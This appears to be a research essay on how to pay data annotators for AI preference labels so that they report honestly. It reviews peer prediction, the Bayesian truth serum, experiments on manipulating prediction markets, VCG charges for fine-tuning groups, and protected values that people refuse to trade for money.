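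This remedy also fails if each customer's stake in a good rating is worth more than the tiny bonus, because nobody will break a false consensus to collect it. The developer could raise the bonus, but that would tempt honest customers to break a genuine consensus, so the developer would have to raise the other payments as well. Jurca and Faltings conclude that no payment scheme can prevent collusion if everybody takes part and can share the money.

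A slanted minority is easier to handle. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) gives a condition under which one form of peer prediction keeps everyone else honest:

(honest share / adversarial share) > (best possible accuracy / accuracy of the honest group)

Accuracy here means 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. If the best possible judge makes each error 10% of the time and the honest group makes each 30% of the time, the ratio on the right is 0.8/0.4, or 2, so adversaries must make up less than a third of the crowd. If the honest group is as accurate as possible, adversaries can make up almost half. The condition protects the incentives of people who respond to pay, but doesn't make the adversaries honest.

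### Experiments without an answer key

The most encouraging experiments use the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people to give their own answer and to guess how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so each person should expect her true answer to be more common than others predict.

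Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up. For some participants, $25 prizes went to the third with the highest truth serum scores, while in the control group they went to a random third. The researchers also offered some people in each group 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. Those competing on their scores claimed to recognize fewer made-up items than the control group did, even when they could earn the 10 cents.

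The reward for lying was small, though. Claiming all 24 made-up items would have earned a participant $2.40, compared with a one-in-three chance of $25. Lying also paid participants directly and didn't affect any shared decision, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when participants want the same result.

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on nearly 4,000 people. Each person flipped a coin five times in private and received a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would average about 50% tails, but without the truth serum only 43% of the reported flips were tails. When people with truth serum scores in the top third also received 50 cents, the figure rose to 47%, so a little over half of the apparent lying disappeared.

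The improvement may have come from the researchers telling participants that an algorithm would assess their honesty, rather than from the scoring formula. One person's coin flip doesn't help predict other people's flips, so the theory gives participants no reason to expect a higher score for telling the truth. In a second experiment, with dice, showing people their scores as they answered was not significantly more effective than just telling them about the algorithm. Such a warning may work once, but it probably won't work on annotators who have done the job long enough to learn what earns them a bonus.

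Repetition can even make peer prediction harmful. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, Lehmann describes an experiment in which people who repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game reported less truthfully than people who had no financial reason to be honest. The players had learned from the payments to coordinate on false answers. Lehmann finds only limited and generally weak evidence that these methods improve honesty.

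Developers can do better if they can check even a few labels. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) argues that occasional checks against trusted evaluations give people stronger incentives than many peer prediction schemes do. If a false label is worth $1 to an annotator through its effect on the model, and the developer checks 5% of labels, the penalty for getting caught must be at least $20 to deter her. Raising that penalty costs the developer less than raising everyone's pay, provided annotators have that much pay to lose. But the developer needs an evaluation it trusts more than its annotators, and it may not have one for a contested political preference.

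## Do other participants cancel out a manipulator?

No affordable payment can stop every small lie by an annotator with a hidden stake. But other people might undo her lies if they could profit from doing so, as traders in a prediction market can.

Suppose the true chance that the panel will call an answer fair is 30%, and a manipulator raises the forecast from 30% to 50% to get the model deployed. Under the quadratic rule with b at $10, this costs her 40 cents on average. A trader who knows the true chance expects to earn the same 40 cents by moving the forecast back. The manipulator can raise it again, but she pays each time, and her losses go to the people who correct her.

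*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that a manipulator may even make the market more accurate. In their model, a manipulator wants the price close to some target, and the other traders don't know exactly what the target is. The traders allow for the push they expect on average, so it has no effect on the price. The part they can't predict lets better-informed traders profit, which gives more people a reason to study the question.

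This argument assumes that the better-informed traders have enough money. *Manipulation resistance of futarchy*, a question on an internet forum about Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets, asks how correction could work when one speculator gains privately from a decision. She would pay more for a share than it is worth, while disinterested traders would not. The disinterested traders can sell shares they don't own, but they must set aside enough money to pay the buyers if the event happens. They also need to trade after the manipulator and have some way to tell her trades from those of an honest person with news.

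### Buying trust

Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, worked out what happens when everybody knows about the stake. In their example, a health agency orders flu vaccine according to a market's forecast of a widespread flu season. Alice works for a vaccine maker and gains more the higher the final forecast is. She trades once, then Bob, who has no stake, trades once, and the market closes. Each has private evidence for or against a high forecast. Bob knows exactly what Alice stands to gain.

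The market uses a logarithmic score. A trader who believes the chance is q but reports r loses, on average,

b × [q × ln(q/r) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))]

Unlike the quadratic penalty, this loss grows without limit as the report approaches 0 or 1.

In one of the paper's examples, scaled up to dollars, b is $100 and raising the final forecast from 0 to 1 is worth $100 to Alice. Based on her evidence alone, she would forecast 64% if it is favorable and 54% if it is not. Whatever Bob knows, the final forecast will be ten percentage points higher if he thinks her evidence is favorable, so convincing him is worth $10 to her.

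If Bob took Alice's reports at face value, she could report 64% when her evidence was unfavorable, losing $2.10 in the market and gaining $10 outside it. Bob can do the same calculation, so he doesn't trust a report of 64%. He also knows she would never spend more than $10 to fool him, so with unfavorable evidence she wouldn't report more than about 74.7%.

If Alice has favorable evidence, she can therefore prove it by reporting 74.7%. This costs her only $2.80, because the number is closer to her true belief than it would be if her evidence were unfavorable. With unfavorable evidence, she does best to report 54%. Bob can tell the two cases apart, so he adds his own evidence and sets the final forecast where it would have been if both had been honest. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers prove their ability by getting schooling that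 doesn't make them more productive but is less of a burden for them than for others.

Alice's report of 74.7% is still false, since she believes 64%. The final forecast is right only because Bob knows how to interpret her exaggeration. A developer that averaged her report with others would get a number that was too high.

Bob can trust a high report in this way only if an Alice with favorable evidence is willing to report at least as high as an Alice who is bluffing. This always holds if her evidence and Bob's are independent. But if Bob's evidence is usually favorable when Alice's is unfavorable, a bluffer may have much more to gain from being believed, and then no report is high enough to show that Alice's evidence is favorable. There can also be equilibria in which Alice gives the same report whatever her evidence, so Bob learns nothing from it. Chen and colleagues consider the informative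 equilibrium more natural, partly because Alice spends no more on her report than she needs to.

### When nobody knows whether she has a stake

Now suppose Bob knows only that Alice might have a stake. If she has no stake and her evidence is favorable, she reports 64%, because that maximizes her pay and she doesn't care whether Bob believes her. But if Bob does believe reports of 64%, Alice will also report 64% when she has a stake and her evidence is unfavorable, again losing $2.10 to gain $10.

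Chen and colleagues proved that in this situation no equilibrium reveals all the information. If stakes are rare, Bob mostly trusts a report of 64%, so the occasional manipulator gets nearly everything she wants. If stakes are common, he discounts the report, so honest people with favorable evidence aren't fully believed. The result holds for any stake large enough to make copying worthwhile, which in the example means above about $21 when b is $100.

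Most annotators' stakes are uncertain in this way. The more hopeful result applies to interests that everybody knows about, such as a red-teamer's follow-up contract.

### Laboratory markets with manipulators

The first experiments suggested that other traders can cancel out manipulators. In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter had people trade an asset that was worth one of three amounts. They told half of the traders one amount it was not worth and told the rest the other, so the traders together had enough information to work out the value. In some markets, half of the traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price. These manipulators tried to push the price up, but the other traders knew the direction of the manipulation and accepted trades at lower prices. Prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

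A follow-up by Oprea and colleagues added observers, who watched the trading and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a particular answer. These manipulators also tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

In both experiments, manipulators paid for their own trading losses but shared the benefits of success, so each did better by leaving the expensive trades to the others. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed both disincentives. Their eight ordinary traders started each round with 300 units of experimental money. A share paid 100 if a hidden event was "black" and nothing if it was "white". Each trader received a hint that was right two times out of three. Forecasters watched the trading and divided an investment between the two events.

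In 16 of 20 rounds, a single manipulator joined the market with 1,200 units, a third of all the money in it. She knew the true event. The researchers paid her only for misleading the forecasters and did not charge her for trading losses. She earned $12.50 a round if the forecasters put everything on the wrong event and $6.25 if they put half.

Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best possible estimate from all eight hints. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Experienced forecasters did no better than chance, and inexperienced ones tended to invest in the wrong event.

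The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, while the ordinary traders lost 9% on average. Knowing the true event must have helped the manipulators. But Deck and colleagues cite an experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz in which a robot trader with no information bought early, sold late and made a profit while the human traders lost money. If manipulators can make money, other traders may not profit from correcting them.

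The researchers deliberately made conditions hard for the market, in some ways harder than necessary. They chose the manipulators from people who had traded in an earlier session, while the ordinary traders were new to the game. They ran only one session of each type, so all the manipulated prices came from the same eight traders. Even without manipulators, prices were a poor guide to the share's value, averaging about 61 when it was worth nothing and 71 when it was worth 100.

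Manipulation left traces in the trading. Rounds with a manipulator had about 26 trades, compared with 16 in other rounds. Manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but made only 22% of the offers to buy or sell, so the balance between open buy and sell offers still contained information. The most successful forecasters followed this balance instead of the price. Deck and colleagues leave open whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit this by distorting the offers too.

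### The damage done by suspicion

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, also studied the people who act on the prices. They ran 14 sessions of 14 rounds, each session with eight traders and four managers. One of three possible states was true, and each state had a security that paid out only if that state was true. The researchers told half of the traders that one of the false states was false, and told the other half the same about the other false state.

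After watching the prices, the managers voted on a policy. The policy that fit the true state earned them 400 units each, either of the other two lost them 400 each, and keeping the status quo earned them 100 each. In some rounds, two traders stood to earn 1,000 units each if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. The other six traders gained and lost along with the managers, so they had a reason beyond their trading profits to correct the prices. In half the sessions, everybody knew whether manipulators were active. In the rest, the other traders and the managers knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were active.

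| Manipulators | Announced to everyone? | True state's security had the highest price | Managers chose the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Yes | 93% | 93% |
| Absent | No | 95% | 76% |
| Present | Yes | 75% | 59% |
| Present | No | 68% | 43% |

Six traders had good reason to counteract two manipulators but only partly succeeded. The manipulators earned more than 600 units a round on average, whereas they would have earned 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly.

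When no manipulators were present but managers couldn't be sure of that, they chose the right policy much less often, even though the prices were as informative as ever. Their votes were worth 237 units on average, while always following the highest price would have earned them 374. When manipulators were present, following the highest price still beat the status quo on average, but managers ignored or opposed the prices so often that their votes were worth less than the 100 units they would have earned by always keeping the status quo. A developer that suspects its annotators of slanting their labels could make the same mistake by throwing out labels that are still useful.

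### Who trades last

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether a second trader is enough to prevent manipulation. The researchers recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and rejected nearly half the candidates for failing a test on the rules. Two urns each held 100 balls, and every participant knew how many in each urn were black. Participants traded in a separate market for each urn. In the main treatment, the researchers drew a ball from the urn with the higher price and canceled the other market. A trader could therefore sometimes earn more by pushing down the price of the better urn, as the trader in the solar and wind example did with the better investment.

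In the first experiment, everyone traded alone. In rounds where lying could pay, people whose prices determined the choice of urn made larger pricing errors than a comparison group whose markets both paid out. Their errors for the two urns together were 5.7 points higher than the comparison group's roughly 33. Over all rounds, the worse urn had the higher price 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% in the comparison group. The effect was small, although manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

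In the second experiment, people traded in pairs, so a partner could profit by correcting a false price. When prices determined the choice of urn, traders' errors were 0.6 points smaller than when the researchers chose the urn at random. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation. But the standard error was five points, so the data are also consistent with an effect as large as the one among people who traded alone.

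None of these traders had a stake in which urn the researchers chose. They could gain only trading profits, and lying put those profits at risk because a partner might reverse the lie. An annotator who values deployment at $300 would worry much less about losing 40 cents. Teschner and colleagues cite another experiment by two of the same researchers, in which traders did have a stake in the decision and manipulation occurred.

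Other participants can't correct a manipulator who trades last. The American Civics Exchange, a market on political outcomes, based its prizes on prices at a monthly deadline. Teschner and colleagues report that traders pushed prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond, and that the exchange switched to a random closing time. Averaging prices over a period also helps. In 2005 and 2006, GE Energy had employees trade on ideas for new technology and funded the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days.

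### Real markets

Prices in real election markets have usually recovered from attempts to manipulate them. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating political stock markets*, examined about a century of such attempts and placed 15 bets of their own during the 2000 US presidential election. Prices almost always moved at first and soon returned close to their earlier level. Before the 1999 Berlin state election, a party emailed its members urging them to buy its contracts to influence voters, but the price changed only temporarily.

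Some traders have lost a lot of money on such markets, though their motives are rarely clear. In the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential campaign, one trader on the exchange Intrade lost about $4 million betting on Mitt Romney. Rothschild and the economist Rajiv Sethi, who studied the exchange's records, considered manipulation a plausible explanation, since a higher price for Romney could have made the race look closer and encouraged his supporters. But the trader may have expected Romney to win, or been hedging investments that would lose value if he did, and the motive can't be determined from the trading records.

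It is also hard to know how a price would have moved without an attack. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem with a randomized experiment on 817 markets at Manifold, a site where people bet with play money and can donate their winnings to charity. In each market they raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

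Other traders pushed the prices back part of the way, quickly in the first week and then more slowly. The effect was still visible after 60 days. It was smaller in markets with more traders and more activity, and in those whose question also had a market on another site. A follow-up in markets with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

This contrasts with the economist Colin Camerer's 1998 racetrack experiment, in which the effect of large bets seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. But he canceled his bets after about 12 minutes, and racegoers may largely agree on what a horse's odds should be. On Manifold, many traders probably had no firm opinion and took the price as evidence. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the price changes they caused lasted because they were small enough to look plausible.

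Traders also have little reason to correct small errors. With b at $10, a trader who corrects a five-point error under the quadratic rule earns two and a half cents on average. Few people would investigate a question for that, so the lies that cost an annotator least are also the ones other traders are most likely to leave uncorrected.

### Is there a correcting annotator?

Ordinary annotation has no equivalent of the trader who corrects a manipulator. Annotators usually can't see one another's labels, and they have no way to bet against a label they think is wrong. Even an annotator who knew that others were slanting their labels would earn nothing by reporting it.

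In the averaging version of the running example, if all 1,000 annotators exaggerate by 0.05, the average is 0.05 too high. One more annotator who reports honestly lowers it by only about 0.00005. To cancel the whole error herself, she would have to report a number 50 below the truth, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. In a market, she could correct the whole error with a single trade. She would expect to earn $25 for that trade if the developer put the whole $10,000 budget into one market by setting b at $10,000.

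Other participants cancel out a manipulator only if the last person to trade has no stake in the forecast. A last trader who would gain $1,000 from moving the forecast from 0 to 1 does best by leaving it 0.05 above what she believes, so the market ends up exactly as wrong as the average. A pool of annotators who all want the same thing may not contain anyone without that stake who could correct the forecast.

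A market also needs an outcome to settle the bets. Preference labels have none, so a market can't correct them. Peer prediction, the usual substitute, can reward an annotator for slanting her labels the way she expects her peers to slant theirs.

Developers can have several people label the same item and use the majority's answer. This corrects errors without anyone having to notice them, and it helps when only a minority of annotators slant their answers. If each of three annotators has a 30% chance of choosing the slanted answer, that answer wins 22% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance, it wins 65% of the time, so voting makes the slant worse when a majority shares it.

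Annotators with opposite stakes can also offset one another without meaning to. If 500 people in the averaging version want the model to give the answer and 500 are just as keen for it not to, their exaggerations cancel and the average is right, even though every report is wrong. With a split of 600 to 400, the average is off by only 0.01. But both sides must be in the pool and care roughly equally. In the ultimatum experiments, nearly everyone who tried to influence the AI pushed it the same way.

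## Could annotators be charged for their influence instead?

Annotators with opposite stakes cancel each other's exaggerations only if the two sides are about equally strong. When one side is stronger, the developer could let it win and charge it for what the others lose. Economists call this the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, after the three researchers who developed it between 1961 and 1973. The developer asks each person how many dollars each option is worth to her, takes the option with the highest total, and charges her

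charge = (the most the others could have had without her) − (what the others get with her)

The simplest case is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the top bids are $10 and $8, the winner pays $8, which is what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have won it.

### Three annotators and two behaviors

Suppose a model can behave in way X or way Y. Ana values X at $300. Ben values Y at $200, and Carla values Y at $50. If all three report their values honestly, X wins by $300 to $250. Without Ana, the other two would have gotten Y, worth $250 to them, so Ana pays $250 and comes out $50 ahead. Ben and Carla pay nothing, because X would have won without either of them.

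None of them can do better by lying. Ana gets the same result at the same price with any claim above $250, because the price depends only on what Ben and Carla report. If she claims less than $250, she loses X and her $50 gain. Ben could get Y by claiming more than $250, but he would then owe $250 for something he values at $200. Carla could get Y by claiming more than $100, but she would then owe $100 for something she values at $50.

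Ausubel and Milgrom give a short general proof in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that honest reporting is in a participant's interest. After the charge, she is left with her own value plus the values the others report, minus an amount she can't affect. She therefore wants the developer to choose the option with the highest sum of her true value and the others' reported values, and the developer does so if she reports honestly.

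Under the quadratic rule with b at $10, a lie can cost an annotator at most $10, however much is at stake. Under VCG, changing a decision costs more when the people who oppose the change have more at stake. If Y were worth ten times as much to Ben and Carla, X would cost Ana $2,500. The developer doesn't have to know anyone's stake beforehand, since annotators have no reason to misstate it. This doesn't contradict the limit that Wüthrich and colleagues proved, because they assumed a fixed budget and a developer that wants its decision to depend only on what annotators believe, whereas a VCG decision depends on their stakes.

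### Charging groups for fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues adapted the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Several groups, such as departments of a company, share one model. Each group reports its size and its own reward model. The developer then trains the model to maximize

sum over groups of (size × average reward for the model's answers) − penalty for moving away from the original model

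Without charges, a group can benefit from understating its score for its least favorite answer, unless that score is already zero. For that case, Sun and colleagues worked out how the trained model would shift if the group changed any of its other scores. Unless these shifts balance out exactly, the group can still benefit from lying.

The proposed remedy is the VCG charge, with the penalty counted as part of what the others get. Suppose a sales department and a legal department share a chatbot that can give a friendly or a cautious answer. Legal values a model that always gives the cautious answer at $1,000 and one that always gives the friendly answer at nothing. Sales values them at $500 and $1,000. The original model gives each answer half the time, and the penalty is $500 × (2p − 1)², where p is how often the trained model gives the friendly answer.

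| | Friendly answers | Worth to sales | Charge to sales | Net gain to sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales is honest | 37.5% | $687.50 | $31.25 | $656.25 |
| Sales claims the cautious answer is worthless | 50% | $750 | $125 | $625 |

Without sales, the model would give the friendly answer 25% of the time. Legal would get $750 less a penalty of $125, or $625. When sales takes part honestly, legal gets $625 less a penalty of $31.25, or $593.75. Sales therefore pays the difference between the two totals, $31.25. Lying makes the model better for sales but raises the charge by more than the improvement is worth.

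Sun and colleagues proved that under this rule each group does best by reporting its preferences and size honestly, whatever the others report. No honest group ends up with a net loss, and the developer never has to pay a group. The proof requires an objective that adds up the groups' satisfaction, so it doesn't cover training meant to help the worst-off group. For common penalties, any other charge that guarantees honesty can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

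Errors in measuring rewards weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the measured rewards are off by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. Computing the charges is a bigger problem, because the developer has to retrain the model without each group, which takes n extra training runs for n groups. The developer could instead compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. It could also stop the extra runs early, which preserves the honesty guarantee but may leave the developer owing money to some groups.

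The researchers tested the rule on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta. They trained versions of it for one goal each, blended them, and let the mechanism choose among the blends. In one test, a group of 4 cared about helpfulness, a group of 5 about harmlessness, and a group of 3 about humor. The table shows the results when the helpfulness group misstated its size.

| Reported size | Value to the group | Charge | Net gain | Total value to all groups |
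|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

The researchers calculated these results; no real group made the choices. The theorem already guaranteed that honesty would do best, but the test shows how much a simple lie can change a real language model when nobody is charged for it.

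In a separate simulation with five groups and ten possible answers, one group raised the score of its favorite answer and lowered that of its least favorite by the same small amount. A shift of 0.001 reduced its net gain by about 0.00001, and a shift ten times as large reduced it by about 77 times as much. As under the quadratic rule, small lies carry almost no penalty, but under VCG the group loses slightly more from them than it gains.

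These rewards don't correspond directly to money, though. Sun and colleagues scale every group's rewards in the same way, for example so that its favorite answer scores 1, and then multiply them by the group's size. Two groups of five therefore count as having equal stakes even if one would pay ten times as much as the other. If the developer charges a group less for a unit of reward than that unit is worth to it, the group still gains by exaggerating, which it could do by overstating its size. The reported size would then work like a bid.

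### Working from comparisons

Few annotators could put a dollar value on every way a model might behave. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, compute the payments from comparisons, which annotators already make. They choose the most informative pairs of options, estimate each person's costs from that person's answers alone, then apply the VCG formula to the estimates. With high probability, the most a person can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. They tested the method on a simulated electricity market where households compare ways of shifting their power use, not on language models.

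The method infers dollar amounts from plain choices by looking at how consistently people choose. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula and assumes that the planner knows how random people's choices are. If people choose the better option 73% of the time when it is worth one dollar more to them, then someone who chooses it 95% of the time must value it at about three dollars more. But an annotator might be that consistent just because she is careful, and the developer would then overestimate her stake.

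VCG also requires the developer to find the best option for the reported values, and nobody can search every possible language model. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, explain that if the developer settles for an option that is only roughly best, participants may gain by misreporting their values. In their scheme, advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's replies. The platform generates several candidate replies and picks one at random, favoring those that advertisers value and that the ordinary chatbot would be likely to give. Soumalias and colleagues use a different payment formula that keeps honesty optimal even with few candidates. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the VCG formula for a similar problem and speeds up the calculation.

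Other recent work avoids charges. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) argues that settling payments with crowd workers for every query is costly, and instead changes how much each worker's feedback counts. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also treat a self-serving misreport as a harm to everyone else, but their methods don't charge for it.

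### What if an annotator can't pay?

Ana's $250 charge is about 17 hours' pay at $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey of American data workers. She values X at more than the charge, but she took the job to earn money.

The developer could pay annotators enough in advance that nobody ends up in debt. An advance doesn't affect honesty as long as it doesn't depend on the annotator's own report. Given what the others report, Ana and Ben could each owe at most $250, and Carla could owe at most $100. If the developer advances these amounts, Ana hands hers back and the other two keep theirs. The developer has then spent $350 to choose an option worth only $50 more to the annotators than the alternative. A fourth annotator with no stake in the choice would collect $50.

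Without an advance, annotators with little money have a reason to lie. Suppose X is worth only $150 to Ana and she has $100 in the bank. If she is honest, Y wins. If she claims $300, X wins and she owes $250, but the developer can collect only $100. She is $50 better off, and any larger claim would have worked just as well.

Refusing claims that people can't afford doesn't solve the problem either. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two radio licenses. One bidder values each license at $1 billion but has only $1.2 billion, so it can bid at most that much for the pair. A second bidder offers $800 million for one license. A third will offer either $1.1 billion for one or nothing. If the third bidder offers nothing, the first wins both licenses only if its bid for a single license is below $400 million. If the third bidder offers $1.1 billion, the first must bid more than $800 million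 for a single license to win anything. No bid is best in both cases, even though the first bidder would owe only $800 million in either, which it can afford.

More elaborate auctions can handle some budget limits. *Auctions with Heterogeneous Items and Budget Limits* (2012) cites a proof that when budgets are private, no auction without randomness can elicit honest bids, allocate items efficiently, and leave no bidder worse off. A randomized auction can do all three.

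Even if every annotator could pay, the richer ones would have more say. Ana's $300 outweighs Ben's and Carla's $250, but perhaps only because $300 matters less to her. Someone earning $15 an hour would have to work 20 hours for it. A developer that wanted its model to reflect its users' views would instead get one that reflected the views of its better-off annotators. Sun and colleagues avoid this by counting each group's members equally, but their charges may therefore not match what the result is worth to a group.

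### Losers who work together

Ben and Carla can get Y for free by lying together, but not by lying separately. If each claims to value Y at $400, Y wins by $800 to $300. Without Ben, Carla's $400 would still have beaten Ana's $300, so Ben pays nothing. Carla pays nothing for the same reason. Ben could also do this alone with a second account. Ausubel and Milgrom describe both tricks in auctions, where two bidders who would otherwise lose can each win a license at a price of zero.

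In a large pool, annotators may not even need to make a plan. Suppose 600 annotators each value X at $300 and 400 each value Y at $300. X wins by $180,000 to $120,000, and nobody pays, because no single report changed the result. If each of the 400 claims $500 instead, Y wins by $200,000 to $180,000, and again nobody pays. An annotator who expects everyone else to be honest neither gains nor loses by claiming $500. If she thinks others on her side might exaggerate, she may as well join in. The charge is therefore weakest against a large group who all want the same thing, which is also the group that does the most damage under the quadratic rule.

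Collusion seems to be less of a threat in ordinary auctions. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that collusion seriously reduces the total value a VCG auction produces only when the colluding group is large. The colluders in that analysis bid too low in order to pay less, and they never win more items than they would have by bidding honestly. Annotators would instead collude by claiming too much, and they would win a decision that applies to everyone.

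### Wants and beliefs

Even when VCG works as intended, the developer learns only what the annotators want. In the threshold version of the running example, an annotator thinks there is a 30% chance that the panel will call the answers fair, and deployment is worth $300 to her. She would honestly report the $300. If nobody else objected, the developer would deploy the model and charge her nothing, without learning her 30% estimate.

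Whether this matters depends on why the developer hired her. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or exercise some authority of their own as representatives of the public. VCG suits only the last role, because it elicits what annotators want, and the other two roles require accurate judgments. But Coyne bases the annotators' authority on their being a random or representative sample, and weighting them by how much they would pay makes the sample less representative.

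Wants also depend on beliefs. Ana may value X at $300 because she thinks it makes the model more accurate, while Ben knows that it doesn't. If Ben told her, she might no longer value X, but he can't include what he knows in a VCG report. Ausubel and Milgrom note that once one participant's value depends on another's information, honesty is no longer guaranteed to be best whatever the others do. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, show that when people privately hold both preferences and relevant information, standard mechanisms can't in general reach the best decision, even under favorable conditions. Their solution is to base payments partly on data that arrive after the decision, such as how users respond to a chatbot's replies. A developer could do something similar if it could observe how the model performs, but for a contested political answer there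 may be nothing to observe.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to handling both. It adds a VCG-style payment, based on occasional audits, to Boutilier's compensation rule. Its participants are language models competing for a limited number of places, so it provides no evidence about how people would respond to the scheme.

### Organizations as payers

Most of the problems with charging for influence come from charging individual workers. Sun and colleagues had other payers in mind, such as hospitals in one city that share the cost of fine-tuning a model. A hospital can pay a $250 charge, and it would have to contribute to the training anyway. The developer knows who its customers are, so a hospital can't easily pose as two customers. The hospitals could still agree to exaggerate together, though a contract could forbid it.

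Companies already pay VCG charges for advertising. Varian and Harris (2014) report in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that Facebook uses a VCG auction and that Google introduced something close to one in late 2012 for ads matched to the text of a web page. Each advertiser pays for the clicks that the others lose because of its presence. Google had considered switching in 2002 but shelved the idea, partly because the auction was harder to explain and advertisers would have had to raise their usual bids. If professional advertisers found the rule hard to follow, annotators working for a few cents an item probably would too.

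Charging organizations works best when they will use the model themselves. Advertisers pay to influence replies that other people will read, so Soumalias and colleagues keep the replies close to those of a chatbot designed for its users. Selling influence over a public chatbot's political answers would be much harder to defend, even if every bidder were honest.

An organization also has to learn its own preferences from people. A hospital that wants a reward model will ask its doctors and nurses to compare answers, and some of them may want the shared model to behave differently than the hospital wants. The charge gives the hospital a reason to report its preferences honestly, but the doctors and nurses don't pay it.

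## Are there stakes that no payment outweighs?

The quadratic rule, the compensation rule and the VCG charge all assume that an annotator's stake has a dollar value. Many people deny that the things they care about most have one. An annotator who says that no amount of money could get her to favor a racist answer may mean it literally, in which case the formulas don't apply to her. Or she may have a price, but one higher than any developer would pay. Offering her money for honest labels could also make her less honest.

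### Preferences without a price

Economists call a preference lexicographic if it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. An annotator with a lexicographic preference for some behavior A compares any two results by A, and looks at her pay only to break a tie:

(A, pay) is better than (A′, pay′) if A > A′, or if A = A′ and pay > pay′

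The formula pay + S × A cannot describe her, however large the stake S is. It implies that enough money would make up for a small reduction in A, and she would refuse that money.

A more complicated formula doesn't help if A and pay can take any value in a range. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no formula can then give each of her options a number so that she always prefers the option with the higher number. If one could, then for each value of A, the number for a payment of $1 would be higher than the number for no payment, with a gap between them. The gaps for two different values of A can't overlap, because she prefers the higher A with no pay to the lower A with $1. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as values of A. But a range contains more values than there are fractions, so the formula can't exist.

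Such an annotator is sometimes honest. In the threshold version of the running example, suppose she wants deployment above all else and believes there is a 30% chance that the panel will call the answers fair. She reports exactly 50%, because that lie gets the model deployed with the least loss of pay, and raising b doesn't change this. If she believes the chance is 60%, an honest report is enough to get the model deployed, so she reports honestly for the money. In the averaging version, any exaggeration increases A, so she always reports 100%. No compensation rule can deduct enough to offset her gain.

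An annotator with a truly lexicographic preference for a better model over more pay would turn down any sum for a label that had even a one-in-a-million chance of making the model worse in her eyes. Psychologists have tested whether people who call a value absolute behave this way.

### Sacred and protected values

In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used that term for values that people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, called them sacred values. When participants in the 2000 study considered trade-offs that put a money price on such a value, they responded with moral outrage and "cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm their own moral standing.

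Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that a person with a protected value seems to treat it as having infinite utility, but they say it isn't clear that infinite utility makes sense. Someone who placed infinite value on preserving forests would have to spend everything she had on them. If she also placed infinite value on human life, she couldn't choose between the two.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firm these values are. They interviewed 50 students about 13 situations, such as electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57% of their answers, the students said no benefit could make the situation acceptable. When the interviewer asked them to look for exceptions, they could think of one for about half of these answers, but they changed only about 10% of them.

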